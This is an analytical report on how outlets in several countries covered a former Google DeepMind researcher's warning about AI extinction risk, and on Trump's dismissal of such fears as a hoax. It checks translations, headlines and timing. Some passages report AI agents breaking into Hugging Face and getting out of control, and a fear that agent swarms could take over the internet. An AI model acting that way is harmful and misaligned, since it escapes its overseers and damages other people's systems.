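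Politis has a three-point summary above its article, labelled as generated by its own AI tool. The summary is milder than the headline, referring to serious risks for humanity instead of death. It keeps Sanders and Bannon but drops Trump and Huang, so someone who read only the summary would think that politicians agreed about the danger. The full article reports that Trump had called the danger a hoax.

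Madata's article ends with an embedded X post from Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, rather than Chughtai's own post, so a Greek reader who wanted the original would have had to look for it.

### French-language outlets

Morocco's Le Matin ran *Un ex-employé de Google alerte sur une IA* (2026) under the headline "A former Google employee warns of an AI that could 'kill us all'". "An AI" might suggest one particular system, but Chughtai meant the technology in general. The summary is closer to his reasoning because it mentions both rapid progress and the risk that people lose control, which is how he connects faster development with extinction.

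Le Matin's article has the newspaper's own byline, but its most likely source is AFP, a French agency that supplies news in French. AFP's English story opened with the same two ideas, that AI was advancing rapidly and could become uncontrollable, and its headline, "Ex-Google worker adds to AI alarm", resembles Le Matin's. If AFP was the source, its report was in circulation by 15:12 UTC on 15 September, more than two and a half hours before the Jamaica Observer published it.

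Developpez.com, a French-language site for software developers, covered two resignations in one headline. It begins *Un chercheur en IA Google démissionne et met en garde* ("A Google AI researcher resigns and warns") and continues, in translation, with the quotation "AI could well kill us all". It then says that an Anthropic researcher had already resigned, saying OpenAI and Anthropic "are playing with our lives".

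Chughtai invited the comparison by writing "I too", which Developpez.com quotes in its summary. Neither wire story used that line, so the site must have worked from the post or from a report that quoted more of it. But the accusation in the second half of the headline came from Coxon, who made it against two other companies. Chughtai criticised the race between developers in general, and none of the reports quotes him as accusing Google of gambling with lives.

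The summary on Developpez.com opens with the broader claim that the researchers responsible for making AI safe now admit that the means of controlling it are inadequate. For programmers, this frames the story as an unsolved engineering problem, which is close to what Chughtai had argued. "The researchers" is too sweeping, though, because the headline rests on two people. A site for programmers is also a poor guide to how France's national newspapers and broadcasters treated the story.

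### Russia

Life.ru, which used the phrase "fear for humanity" in its headline, discloses in a site-wide notice that it operates with financial support from Russia's Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media. The article, filed under "USA" and "Technology", does not mention the ministry, Russian AI policy or Russian developers.

Life.ru covers the main parts of Chughtai's case in about half a dozen sentences. He thought that systems more intelligent than people in many fields could appear within the next few years, but that disaster was still avoidable if developers slowed the race and gave society time to respond to new risks. The headline mentions only the fear, not the remedy. The article describes the warning as another alarming signal from inside the biggest AI companies and cites no one who disagreed.

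Life.ru cites Coxon and Joe Benton as evidence of a pattern. It says Benton, a safety specialist, left Anthropic for METR, but it doesn't quote him or say when or why he moved. Life.ru doesn't mention Engels, who had also joined METR and would have been an even better example because he came from Google DeepMind itself.

The weekly newspaper Argumenti Nedeli went much further that evening. Its headline, *Еще один эксперт бьет тревогу из-за наступления нейросетей* (Averyanova, 2026), means "Another expert sounds the alarm over the advance of neural networks", and the Russian word for "advance" can also mean a military offensive. Chughtai had left two months earlier, but the article's first sentence describes him as a safety specialist who "suddenly" resigned because he feared that AI would destroy humanity "very soon".

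Averyanova, the paper's deputy editor-in-chief, reports that Chughtai expects companies to be able to build superintelligence soon. In her opening sentence, she presents the end of humanity as equally close. That is a different forecast, and Chughtai gave no date for human extinction.

Averyanova writes that Benton and Coxon both fear AI will destroy humanity in the not too distant future, but she gives no quotation from Benton to support this. His move to an evaluation group is not evidence by itself that he expects extinction, because people may join such a group for many reasons.

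Averyanova's article quotes one of Chughtai's sentences in the same Russian words that Life.ru had used eight hours earlier. Both translations say he is "firmly convinced", where he had written that he "earnestly" believed. Two translators working separately would be unlikely to produce the same full sentence, so Averyanova probably took it from Life.ru or from a source that both used. She also quotes his doubt that these systems will do what people want, which Life.ru does not, so she did not rely on Life.ru alone.

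Her article about Chughtai left out the hope and the remedy, and quoted no sceptic. The paper published a separate story the same day about China's view that stirring up fear benefits nobody, so its regular readers could have come across a different opinion there.

On 26 September the Russian technology site 3DNews, citing Business Insider, reported another departure from Google DeepMind.

### Ukraine

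The Ukrainian magazine Focus retold more of Chughtai's argument than either Russian outlet did. Iryna Semerenko's article *Має потенціал знищити усіх нас* (2026) links to his post on X and follows it from beginning to end. The full headline means "'Has the potential to destroy us all': specialist resigned from Google DeepMind out of fear of AI".

Semerenko includes Chughtai's example of how fast AI has progressed, which the agencies left out. In her paraphrase, AI could do little when he entered the field, but four years later swarms of OpenAI's agents easily solve extremely hard mathematical problems and increasingly get out of control. She also reports his forecast that companies could build systems far beyond human ability in every field within the next few years, which gives a rough timescale for the technology but not for human extinction.

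She then quotes at length his comparison between a misaligned superintelligence and the agents in the Hugging Face incident. The last part covers his optimism, his call for companies to coordinate and keep to a pace people can cope with, and his view that safe AI is the key problem of this century. She mentions Coxon only at the end, so the article is more about Chughtai's reasons than a wave of resignations. She includes no critics.

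Some of her own phrasing is more dramatic than the post. She writes that Chughtai had concluded that AI has a fairly high potential to "settle scores" with humanity. The phrase implies a grudge, but a misaligned system could do enormous harm without any hostility to people.

Focus published the article in Ukrainian and Russian in the same minute. The Russian headline includes the phrase "capable of destroying us all", where the Ukrainian one uses "has the potential to". Both versions have the same author and argument, so small differences between headlines in different languages don't necessarily reflect different editorial views.

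A few hours later the technology site InternetUA republished a report by the news agency RBC-Ukraine as *Гра з життями людей* (2026). The headline means "Playing with people's lives: scientists are quitting Google and OpenAI en masse over the AI threat". The report names two people who resigned, Chughtai and Coxon. Coxon had worked at OpenAI, but he had just left Anthropic, which the headline omits.

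The report is far calmer than its headline and gives one of the fullest accounts of what Chughtai wanted. It quotes him on avoiding the race between companies and on a pace that society can handle. It also quotes his reason for wanting more transparency: to make sure that AI companies are not imposing an unacceptable level of risk on everyone else. His argument is about who may decide to take the risk, and it does not depend on extinction being likely. Coxon had made much the same point.

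RBC-Ukraine credits Chughtai's post, but it probably used Bloomberg too, because its account closely resembles the one Phoenix based on Bloomberg. Both report that Coxon accused his two former employers of gambling with lives and call the support from Altman and Musk a rare show of solidarity. Both also take the move to BlueDot Impact from Chughtai's LinkedIn profile and describe the organisation as training people from different fields in AI safety. Reuters did not report that move.

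### Israel and Japan

In Israel, the business daily Globes published *חוקר מגוגל דייפמיינד מזהיר* (2026) on the afternoon of 15 September. Its headline translates as "Another researcher leaves, this time from Google DeepMind, and he too warns: 'AI has the potential to kill us all'". A shorter title, displayed by search engines and social networks, has only "Researcher from Google DeepMind warns" before the quotation. The full headline presents Chughtai as one of a series of departing researchers. Because the shorter title mentions neither the others nor his resignation, he appears to be alone in his warning and might seem to still work there.

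Globes ran an unusually complete summary under its headline. It describes alignment, without using the term, as finding ways to make AI systems act in line with people's intentions. It then gives Chughtai's argument that capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to control them, and his call for slower development and more transparency. The headline and summary together convey both why he was worried and what he proposed, which neither wire story did.

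Gigazine, a Japanese technology news site, retold most of Chughtai's argument, as did Semerenko's article in Focus. The news agencies chose to keep their stories short. Chughtai's post was public, so they could have included his reasons as well as his most alarming sentence.

### What the framing depended on

Articles in every language kept the warning of death or destruction and the connection with a larger wave of concern. At least eight of the ten mention Coxon. Six headlines use some version of Chughtai's phrase about AI killing or destroying "us all". The Reuters text had little visible influence on these outlets. None of their headlines uses "kill all humans", the wording in Reuters's headline, and the Greek, Russian, Chinese and RBC-Ukraine reports omit Hubinger's estimate, which Reuters put near the top.

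Remedies and opponents varied much more:

| Outlet | Source it credits or resembles | What Chughtai wanted | Opponents of the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix (China) | Bloomberg | Not reported, though his optimism is | None |
| Madata (Greece) | Newsbeast, probably from AFP | Not reported | Trump |
| Politis (Cyprus) | Probably AFP | Not reported | Trump and Huang |
| Life.ru (Russia) | None credited | A slower race, with time to respond | None |
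| Argumenti Nedeli (Russia) | None credited, shares a quotation with Life.ru | Not reported | None |
| Focus (Ukraine) | Chughtai's post | Coordination and a manageable pace | None |
| InternetUA (Ukraine) | RBC-Ukraine, from the post and probably Bloomberg | Coordination, a slower pace and transparency | None |

Each outlet's source explains much of this. Chughtai's opponents appear only in the two articles that follow AFP, which gave them several paragraphs. The two Ukrainian reports credit his post, and both include his proposals. The post contains his whole argument but no reply to it, and neither Ukrainian outlet seems to have looked for one. None of the seven articles includes both his proposals and his opponents, and two include neither.

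An outlet's country explains less about its framing. Outlets in Greece and Cyprus published the same text. The two Russian outlets used the same quotation, but one framed it with hope and the other as hopeless. State support does not obviously explain that difference, since Life.ru, which receives ministry money, published the more balanced account of Chughtai's views. One or two articles per country are too few to establish a national style.

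The type of outlet also does not predict the tone very well. InternetUA, a technology site, had the most exaggerated headline of the ten, evidently to attract readers, but the report beneath it was among the most informative. Madata, InternetUA and Argumenti Nedeli added most of their alarm in the headline and opening lines, where editors had the most freedom.

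## Did the reports match what the two men said?

Most reports got Chughtai's main sentence right. Reuters, AFP and The News International all correctly quoted him as writing that AI has "the potential to kill us all". Developpez.com also translated the sentence before it, in which he said he was extremely concerned about the technology's "default trajectory". A default is what happens if nobody changes course, so he was describing a danger he thought people could still avoid.

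The mistakes were mostly in headlines, translations and paraphrases. Some made the warning sound more certain or shortened the time left to act on it. Others misstated the two men's jobs, their reasons for leaving or when they left.

### Who said "kill all humans"?

Reuters opened its story by reporting that a former Google DeepMind employee had warned that AI could "kill all humans". Three paragraphs later, it quoted his post, where he wrote "kill us all".

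The phrase in the opening came from Evan Hubinger at Anthropic. Fortune (2026) quotes his reply to Coxon, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Reuters paraphrased that reply in its third paragraph. The phrase does not appear in any passage that news outlets quoted from Chughtai's thread. Unless Chughtai used it in a part that none of them quoted, Reuters attributed Hubinger's words to him.

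The headline is easier to defend than the opening sentence because it describes Chughtai as adding to "warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'", and Hubinger's reply was one of those warnings. The opening sentence continues directly into Chughtai's own point about time running out, so most readers would think he had said all of it.

The two phrases mean the same thing, so the misquotation did not change the danger he described, but it made him easier to confuse with Hubinger.

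Engels was misquoted too, but in a way that weakened his warning. Kanchwala put "AI can cause serious harm in the next five years" in quotation marks as a subheading. Hindustan Times quoted Engels as writing "immense harm", and the Chinese wording in IT之家 means "enormous harm". Kanchwala's version is considerably weaker, because "serious harm" could describe a bad industrial accident.

### From "potential" to "will"

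Sangbad Pratidin changed the certainty of the warning the most. Its headline has এআই আমাদের মেরে ফেলবে, "AI will kill us", in quotation marks, with the verb in the plain future tense. Bengali needs only one more word to say "may kill" (মেরে ফেলতে পারে), so lack of space hardly explains the choice.

Reportedly, neither man wrote anything that supports the word "will". Something that has the potential to happen may never happen, and Chughtai went on to argue that people could prevent it.

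Developpez.com printed two versions of the same statement, both in quotation marks. The headline had "L'IA pourrait bien tous nous tuer" ("AI could well kill us all"), which suggests that this is fairly likely. The summary had "a le potentiel de tous nous tuer" ("has the potential to kill us all"), which is an exact translation of what he wrote.

Other editors wrote striking headlines without changing Chughtai's meaning. In Norway, *Enda en KI-forsker tar hatten sin og går* ("Yet another AI researcher takes his hat and goes") (Knudsen, 2026) used "KI har potensial til å ta livet av oss alle" ("AI has the potential to take all our lives"). Hindustan Times wrote that AI "may 'kill us all'", putting only Chughtai's own words in the inner quotation marks.

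It is harder to check how likely Engels thought immense harm was. IT之家 put 高得吓人 ("frighteningly high") in quotation marks, presenting it as Engels's own description of the probability. Kanchwala reported a "real, if hard-to-quantify, chance", which sounds much calmer. Both reports could be fair if his post contained both ideas. A 10% chance of a catastrophe could be frighteningly high even though the catastrophe probably wouldn't happen, so the Chinese phrase doesn't show that Engels expected one.

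### "Running out of time" in four languages

Chughtai's main sentence has two parts, one about the danger and one about the time left to avoid it. The translations differ more on the second part. Literal translations are in brackets below.

| Version | The danger | The time left |
|---|---|---|
| English, the original post | "I earnestly believe that AI has the potential to kill us all" | "we might be running out of time to avoid this outcome" |
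| Greek, Politis and Madata | Πιστεύω ειλικρινά ότι η ΤΝ έχει τη δυνατότητα να μας σκοτώσει όλους ("I sincerely believe that AI has the ability to kill us all") | ίσως είναι πολύ αργά για να το εμποδίσουμε ("perhaps it is too late for us to prevent it") |
| French, Developpez.com | Je crois sincèrement que l'IA a le potentiel de tous nous tuer ("I sincerely believe that AI has the potential to kill us all") | nous pourrions être à court de temps ("we could be short of time") |
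| Russian, Life.ru | Я твёрдо убеждён, что ИИ способен погубить человечество ("I am firmly convinced that AI is capable of destroying humanity") | у нас, возможно, кончается время, чтобы это предотвратить ("our time to prevent this is perhaps running out") |

In English, "might" means that Chughtai was unsure whether time was running out, but that some was left either way. In the Greek version, the uncertainty is about whether any time is left at all. Chughtai asked companies to slow down, which would be pointless if it were already too late.

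Politis printed the mistranslated sentence twice, under the headline and in the article, and Madata printed it once. Neither reported his proposals, so their readers had no reason to doubt that he had nearly given up. A single translator probably made the mistake, because the two sites share a source and AFP, the likely original source, has the sentence right in English.

Life.ru translated the part about time accurately. Its verb, кончается, describes something that is still running out, and возможно ("perhaps") expresses the same uncertainty as "might". Its translation of the first part is less exact because it replaced "earnestly", which describes how sincere a belief is, with "firmly convinced", which describes how confident the person is. Someone can sincerely believe that a danger exists and still be unsure about much of the argument for it. The Greek and French translators avoided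 this by using adverbs that mean "sincerely".

The French phrase "à court de temps" can mean having little time or having none. It is a little more pessimistic than the original but compatible with it.

The Greek text contains a second error that may be worse, because it removes Chughtai's main argument. He had written that AI capabilities "are improving much faster than our understanding of AI alignment". Politis leaves out alignment and quotes him as saying that they are improving "με ταχύτητα που ξεπερνά την αντίληψή μας", "at a speed that exceeds our comprehension". Chughtai had compared two fields of research and found one too slow, which suggests speeding that one up or slowing the other down. That remedy is lost when the technology is described as simply beyond human comprehension. Madata made the same mistake when it paraphrased Chughtai's sentence.

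IT之家 changed what Engels wrote about time in a similar way. Its article quotes him as writing "we need more time", but its headline ends with 我们可能没时间了, "we may have no time left". Asking for more time implies that Engels thought there was still a chance of getting it. IT之家 published the report the day before Chughtai posted, so it cannot have confused the two men's statements.

Baig dropped "might" in The News International, writing that, according to Chughtai, society "is running out of time". Her next paragraph quotes him correctly. An inaccurate paraphrase next to an accurate quotation is less harmful than a mistranslated quotation, because readers can see the difference.

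### Job titles and labels

Chughtai was a research engineer, according to the LinkedIn profile that Reuters consulted. He had also co-authored research papers, so the many outlets that called him a researcher were not exaggerating.

Madata's headline called him a former στέλεχος. The word often means an executive, but Greek newspapers also use it for staff without a senior management post, so it is more vague than false. The article itself correctly calls him a research engineer. The summary of Knudsen's article is harder to justify, because it describes Chughtai as a "Google Deepmind-topp", a top figure at the company. None of the reports mentions a management post.

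Engels's job title was exaggerated the most. Punjabi Jagran called him Google's chief AI scientist, while MATS lists him as a research scientist on one team. Inflated titles make a warning seem more authoritative, since readers may assume a chief scientist has seen all of a company's work and speaks for many colleagues. Chughtai and Engels specialized in the subject they were warning about, which is a better reason to listen to them than seniority would be.

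The News International placed Chughtai among a "growing chorus of whistleblowers". A whistleblower usually reveals wrongdoing or a danger that an organisation has hidden. Chughtai based his reasons on public information, such as the speed of progress and the Hugging Face incident, and Engels also cited incidents that were already public. None of the reports describes either man as disclosing confidential information or accusing Google of misconduct. The word fits in the looser sense of any insider who speaks out, but it encourages readers to think that the two men had revealed new evidence, when they had given their expert judgement of public evidence.

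The Express Tribune created a smaller confusion with its subheading, "Bilal Chughtai joins Anthropic researchers echoing fears over AI's 'default trajectory'". It meant he had joined them in warning about AI, but a hurried reader might think he had gone to work for Anthropic.

### Did they leave because of the danger?

Engels said he left because of the risks he warned about, so the headlines that connected his departure to his warning were justified. Kanchwala reports that Engels moved to METR because he believed the stakes were so high, and IT之家 reports that he left because the risks had become too high.

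They could still give the wrong idea of his relationship with Google. He had enjoyed his work there and left for a job evaluating AI models. Mathrubhumi's English description says he resigned "over extreme AI safety risks", which sounds like a protest against his employer. None of the reports quotes him criticising Google in particular.

The evidence that Chughtai resigned because of his beliefs about AI is weaker. He wrote "I recently resigned from Google DeepMind", described his work there, and then said what he believed about AI, without saying that the belief had led him to resign. Hindustan Times nevertheless reported that he had resigned "citing fears", Life.ru that he had left out of fear for humanity, and Moneycontrol Hindi that fear of AI had made him quit.

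These outlets may well be right. He announced his resignation and his warning together, and he planned to work on reducing catastrophic risk in his next job. But people often have several reasons for leaving a job, and someone can move to work that seems more useful without wanting to escape the old job. The outlets could have accurately reported that he had left Google DeepMind and was now warning about AI.

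The summary above Kanchwala's article goes further and states that both men "resigned after raising concerns". That suggests they complained, perhaps inside the company, before they left. But both had left before they posted, and none of the reports mentions an earlier complaint.

### What the July departure changes

Chughtai left Google DeepMind in July and posted on 14 September, six to eleven weeks later. Headlines with "quits" or "resigns" made it look as if he left when he posted. Developpez.com used the present tense "démissionne" ("resigns"), and Kanchwala wrote that the two men "have announced their resignation".

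Chughtai was partly responsible for this, because he called his resignation recent and gave no date. English and French headlines also often use the present tense for past events. An editor who saw only the post could easily have assumed he had just left. Reuters avoided the mistake by checking his LinkedIn profile and calling him an "ex-Google DeepMind researcher" in the headline.

Chughtai had left at least five weeks before Coxon announced his resignation on 7 September, so Coxon's example cannot have persuaded him to leave. It may have persuaded him to speak publicly, since he wrote "I too am extremely concerned" in his post. The same applies to Amodei's call for a slowdown on 12 September. A willingness to speak in public spread that week, but readers who thought Chughtai had just quit could reasonably have imagined that researchers were resigning one after another in response to the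 same events.

The reports about Engels are less misleading, because he had left only three weeks before his post. Hindustan Times used "quits" in its headline and the more accurate "recently left" in its description.

The earlier date does not weaken Chughtai's warning and, if anything, makes his departure harder to dismiss as a reaction to that week's excitement. He may have thought for some time about what to say, although none of the reports explains why he waited.

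### Whether safety was still possible

Chughtai thought people could get through the arrival of advanced AI safely. Five of the 11 accounts of his warning reported this view: Reuters, The News International, Life.ru, the Chinese portal Phoenix and the Ukrainian magazine Focus. Kanchwala and the news agency RBC-Ukraine gave his proposals, which imply the same view. The other four (AFP, Politis, Madata and the Russian weekly Argumenti Nedeli) left out both the view and the proposals.

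Four of these accounts, slightly more than a third, left out the hopeful part. Politis and Madata probably relied on AFP, so three of the four omissions may come from one decision at that news agency. He had argued that AI might kill everyone unless companies changed what they were doing, and without that condition his statement reads as a prediction that nobody can act on.

Some reports that kept the hopeful part changed it. Baig wrote that avoiding disaster required "international coordination", and her subheading included a call for a "global" slowdown. But she quotes Chughtai on avoiding a "manic race between AI companies". Companies could agree among themselves to slow down without a treaty, though competitors in several countries might find that difficult without government help. Amodei had called for international cooperation two days earlier, and Baig may have combined the two proposals.

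## What did Trump call a hoax, and how did Polish coverage report it?

Trump used the word "hoax" for the claim that AI will take over the world and destroy humanity. He had already done so on Monday 14 September, more than two and a half hours before Bilal Chughtai posted his warning. Trump did not name Chughtai or Josh Engels in any of the posts that news outlets quoted. Reporters put his dismissal next to the researchers' warnings, and one Polish headline made it look like a direct reply.

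### The posts in order

Trump was defending AI against its critics before any of the September warnings. On 31 August, a week before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote on Truth Social that communities should refuse data centres only if they want to end up "backwards and poor". Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) described this as a political gamble, because data centres were unpopular and the midterm elections were nine weeks away. He also wrote that "China could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers will be ‘backwards’*.

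Dario Amodei called for an AI slowdown on 12 September, which gave Trump a new target. In Ireland the next day, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026). His posts about a hoax began on Monday 14 September. News reports link to these Truth Social posts, and the post number in each link shows roughly when he posted it.

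| 14 September, US Eastern time | Post |
|---|---|
| 9:58 a.m. | Trump describes a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and says a strong, smart president is the only guardrail AI needs |
| 1:33 p.m. | Trump asks why business leaders would want regulation, and calls the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax |
| 4:14 p.m. | Chughtai posts his warning on X |
| Between about 4:33 and 5:13 p.m. | Trump publishes three more posts, including "I am the Hoax Buster" |

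In the morning post, Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. He said his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing bad things and accused Amodei of pretending to be a perfect little angel. The passages outlets quoted from this post do not include the word "hoax".

Trump wrote in the early afternoon that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax, as quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), a copy of an Associated Press story. He compared the supposed hoax to the Russia investigation, Ukraine and his two impeachments.

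Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) reports that Trump's last three posts came within 20 minutes. In the first, he called AI's critics "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and said they were working for people who did not have American interests at heart. In the second, he named himself the Hoax Buster and mocked the idea of robots "marching into our Cities", which he called wilder than the Russia hoax or "the Global Warming Scam". In the third, he blamed Democrats for the claim that AI would take over the world. The Associated Press also reports that he suggested the people who wanted guardrails on AI were the same ones who had warned about climate change.

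### Was Trump answering Chughtai?

Trump's last three posts came between about 20 minutes and an hour after Chughtai's, so he could have seen it, but nothing he wrote suggests that he had. He had already called the same idea a hoax at 1:33 p.m., and the earliest known copy of the Reuters story on Chughtai appeared about eight hours after Trump's last post. Amodei is the only critic Trump is reported to have named that day.

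All the posts came after Engels's warning of 12 September, but no outlet reports Trump mentioning him or his forecast either.

AFP said that Coxon's statement had renewed attention to AI safety and prompted Trump to comment, which fits the timing. But its story links Chughtai's argument to Trump's dismissal with the word "however", so a reader could easily think that Trump was replying to Chughtai. The News International's *Trump says AI fears are a ‘sick conspiracy’* (2026) begins with Trump and introduces Chughtai later, as one more expert speaking out. This makes it clearer that they were contributing to the same debate, not answering each other.

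### What the word covered

A hoax is a deliberate deception, so by using the word Trump claimed both that the danger was not real and that somebody knew this. In the passages that outlets quoted, he offered no evidence that anybody knew.

AFP reported that Trump had dismissed "warnings about the risks of AI" as hoaxes. This is broader than most of what he wrote, which was usually about AI taking over or destroying the world, but it is a fair summary because he also referred to "all other things bad."

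Reuters and The News International instead applied the word "hoax" to the AI industry's call for regulation. Trump's posts of 14 September don't support this. He called the danger a hoax, though he also thought the call for regulation was bad business and described a conspiracy against AI. The mistake is understandable, because he asked about regulation and used the word "hoax" in the same post.

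The difference matters for Chughtai. Someone can doubt that companies sincerely want regulation and still believe AI is dangerous, so Reuters readers could have thought Trump was questioning only the companies' motives.

Trump also rejected a stronger claim than Chughtai had made. He denied that AI "is going to" take over the world, whereas Chughtai had written that AI had the potential to kill everyone and that people could still prevent this. Neither researcher is reported to have mentioned robots marching into cities, and Chughtai's main example, the Hugging Face incident, involved only software.

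*Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) reports that on Saturday 19 September, Trump included "the decimation, or destruction, of AI" in a list of hoaxes he attributed to Democrats. He said this one had begun with the attack on data centres. He was now using "hoax" to include a political campaign against AI, so Reuters' reading, published four days earlier, fits this post better than the posts Reuters was reporting on.

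Stan checked the part about Democrats against a New York Times and Siena College poll of 1,503 likely voters. The poll found that 61% opposed building data centres to power AI, including 75% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans. Too many Republicans shared this opposition for the campaign to be simply a Democratic invention. The poll is weaker evidence about fear of extinction, since people can oppose data centres without believing that AI will wipe out humanity.

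### Competition with China

Trump mainly argued against slowing down because China would benefit. He wrote that China was the only one happy about the conspiracy, and that whoever won AI would win everything. He also claimed that Xi Jinping had recently ruled out any Chinese limits on AI. Stan notes that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this.

If American companies slowed down and Chinese companies did not, China might build the most powerful systems first, and the US government would have little control over how safe they were. Sam Altman of OpenAI accepted that slowing down would have a downside but thought it was still worth doing. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote that weekend, and he asked for the government's help with international coordination.

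Amodei replied that he worried a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet in six to 12 months. Without guardrails, he wrote, the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars or more. An uncontrolled swarm could do that damage to the United States even if an American company had built it.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the winner of the race would control what it built. Trump assumed it would. Chughtai and Engels argued that nobody yet knows how to make very powerful AI reliably do what people want. If they are right, finishing first is much less valuable, but that alone would not persuade China to slow down. Neither man is reported to have explained how to get China to agree, which is the biggest gap in their case as news outlets presented it.

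The News International reported that Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September and that AI safety was likely to come up. Trump could have used the meeting to find out whether China would agree to limits, though he gave no sign in his posts that he wanted any.

### Growth, guardrails and motives

Trump argued that AI and data centres were "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". PC Format's *Istnieje chory spisek przeciwko sztucznej inteligencji i centrom danych* (2026) reports that he ranked AI above oil, gold, diamonds and the internet. As an example of what America stood to lose, he wrote that Google wanted to build a massive plant in Finland because permits were too hard to get in the United States. Google had announced a €13 billion investment in four Finnish data centre sites the week before, but Stan notes that Trump cited no statement from the company about permits.

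The people giving the warnings mostly agreed with Trump about the benefits and wanted to slow development, not end it. A technology can be both extremely valuable and extremely dangerous, so the size of the risk can't be judged from the size of the expected gains. But larger gains mean that more is lost by slowing down, which is a reason to ask for good evidence first.

Trump also argued that no new rules were needed because the United States had "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His government has considerable power over AI companies, and the threat of prosecution may make them more careful, but that power did not prevent OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face in July. Punishing a company after an accident or ordering it to stop does not make its models reliably do what people intend, which was the problem Chughtai and Engels had described.

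His example of this power was Anthropic. PCh24.pl's *Donald Trump nazwał alarmizm AI „ściemą”. Mówił o wielkim spisku* (2026) connects it to a dispute in February, when Amodei refused to keep working with the Pentagon unless the contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The administration imposed sanctions on Anthropic and excluded its Claude models from government systems. If Trump meant this dispute, it was an odd example of a guardrail, because Anthropic had wanted stricter limits than the government did.

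He was also suspicious of the companies' motives, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". But their call for regulation could equally be a reason to believe them, because people seldom argue against their own financial interests unless they are sincere.

PCh24.pl offers a better version of the suspicion, which it attributes to unnamed experts. Strict safety rules and teams of auditors are expensive, so they could protect the largest companies from new competitors. Talk of an apocalyptic technology could also persuade investors to value a company more highly before it goes public.

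Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, has gone further, blaming AI alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). He and the other hosts of the podcast "All In" suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected with the elections and the growing threat from open-source AI.

The commercial explanation does not fit Chughtai or Engels very well, because both had left Google for non-profits and Engels had turned down Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks could reply that such non-profits belong to the network he describes, but being paid to work on a danger does not show that someone is lying about it. The motives of Amodei or Altman are also not evidence about two researchers who worked for neither.

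### Jensen Huang on stage

Trump found an ally in Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On the same Monday, Trump phoned Huang during Huang's live interview at the All In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put the call on speakerphone in front of thousands of executives, investors and founders. Trump told them that an AI takeover was a hoax and that "the robots will not be taking over", Basu reports.

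Huang's objection was more specific than Trump's. AFP reported that he called predictions that AI could destroy humanity "irresponsible" and "not grounded on science". This objection doesn't require anyone to be lying, since a researcher could sincerely believe in the danger and still frighten people without enough evidence.

His criticism is strongest against numerical forecasts such as Evan Hubinger's, which rest on personal judgement. It is weaker against the incidents that Chughtai and Engels cited, because those had happened and people could study them, though they could easily disagree about what the incidents meant for much more capable systems. A confident prediction that AI will never escape human control would also need scientific support.

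Huang also had a financial interest in the answer, since slower AI development would probably mean fewer orders for Nvidia. Anyone who distrusts Amodei because of his company's interests has the same reason to be careful with Huang, though that interest doesn't make Huang wrong.

### "Ściema" in the Polish press

In Poland, Geekweek, the technology section of the web portal Interia, tied Trump to Chughtai most closely. Krzysztof Sulikowski's article of 15 September, *AI może zgładzić ludzkość. Trump uznał te obawy za mistyfikację*, has a different headline on the page, "Badacz z Google ostrzegł, że AI może zgładzić ludzkość. Trump nazywa to ściemą" ("Google researcher warned that AI may wipe out humanity. Trump calls it a con").

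In this headline, "it" can only refer to the researcher's warning, so readers would naturally think that Trump was responding to that warning. "Google researcher" also suggests that Chughtai still worked there, although he had left in July. The verb "może" ("may" or "can") accurately conveys the uncertainty of what he wrote.

Sulikowski is more careful below the headline. He writes that Trump was reacting to warnings from researchers and company bosses, and that he dismissed concerns about the technology's safety. This is much closer to the posts than Reuters' version. Sulikowski also says that those giving the warnings called for safety switches and slower development, though neither Chughtai nor Engels is reported to have asked for switches.

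The article uses two words for "hoax". "Mistyfikacja" is the more formal word for a deliberate deception. "Ściema" is slang for a con or a made-up story, which suits the tone of Trump's posts. Both keep his accusation of dishonesty.

Sulikowski's translation of "Hoax Buster", "Pogromca Mitów", loses that accusation. It means "slayer of myths", and people can sincerely believe a myth. It is also the singular of *Pogromcy mitów*, the Polish title of the television series *MythBusters*, whose presenters tested popular beliefs with experiments. The name therefore makes Trump sound more like a fact-checker than someone exposing a fraud. In Hungary, Euronews' *Színre lép az álhírleplező* (2026) uses a word that means roughly "exposer of fake news", which keeps the idea of deception.

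Sulikowski writes that the warnings caused stock markets to fall. The News International reported that AI-related shares fell around the world on Monday. Chughtai appears in the Geekweek headline, but his post cannot have caused the fall, because he published it 14 minutes after regular trading ended in New York and hours after the European exchanges closed. Amodei's call for a slowdown, published over the weekend, is a much more likely cause, though other news could have contributed.

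Geekweek also reports that Chinese experts attribute American worries about AI to a wish to keep an economic advantage and fear of fast-growing competition from Beijing. Trump had said nearly the opposite, that the worries were helping China. Both claims concern who benefits from the warnings, not whether AI systems are safe.

PCh24.pl, a Catholic news site, based its report on a story from PAP, the Polish Press Agency. The report presents Trump's post as a response to Amodei and mentions Coxon, but leaves out Chughtai and Engels. PAP may have finished its story too early to include Chughtai, who posted at 10:14 p.m. Polish time on Monday.

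PCh24.pl reports in its headline that Trump called AI alarmism a "ściema", but the article leaves out that statement and quotes only his morning post, on guardrails and the "chory spisek" ("sick conspiracy"). It gives the longest account of why companies might exaggerate the danger and includes no reply from anyone who thinks the danger is real.

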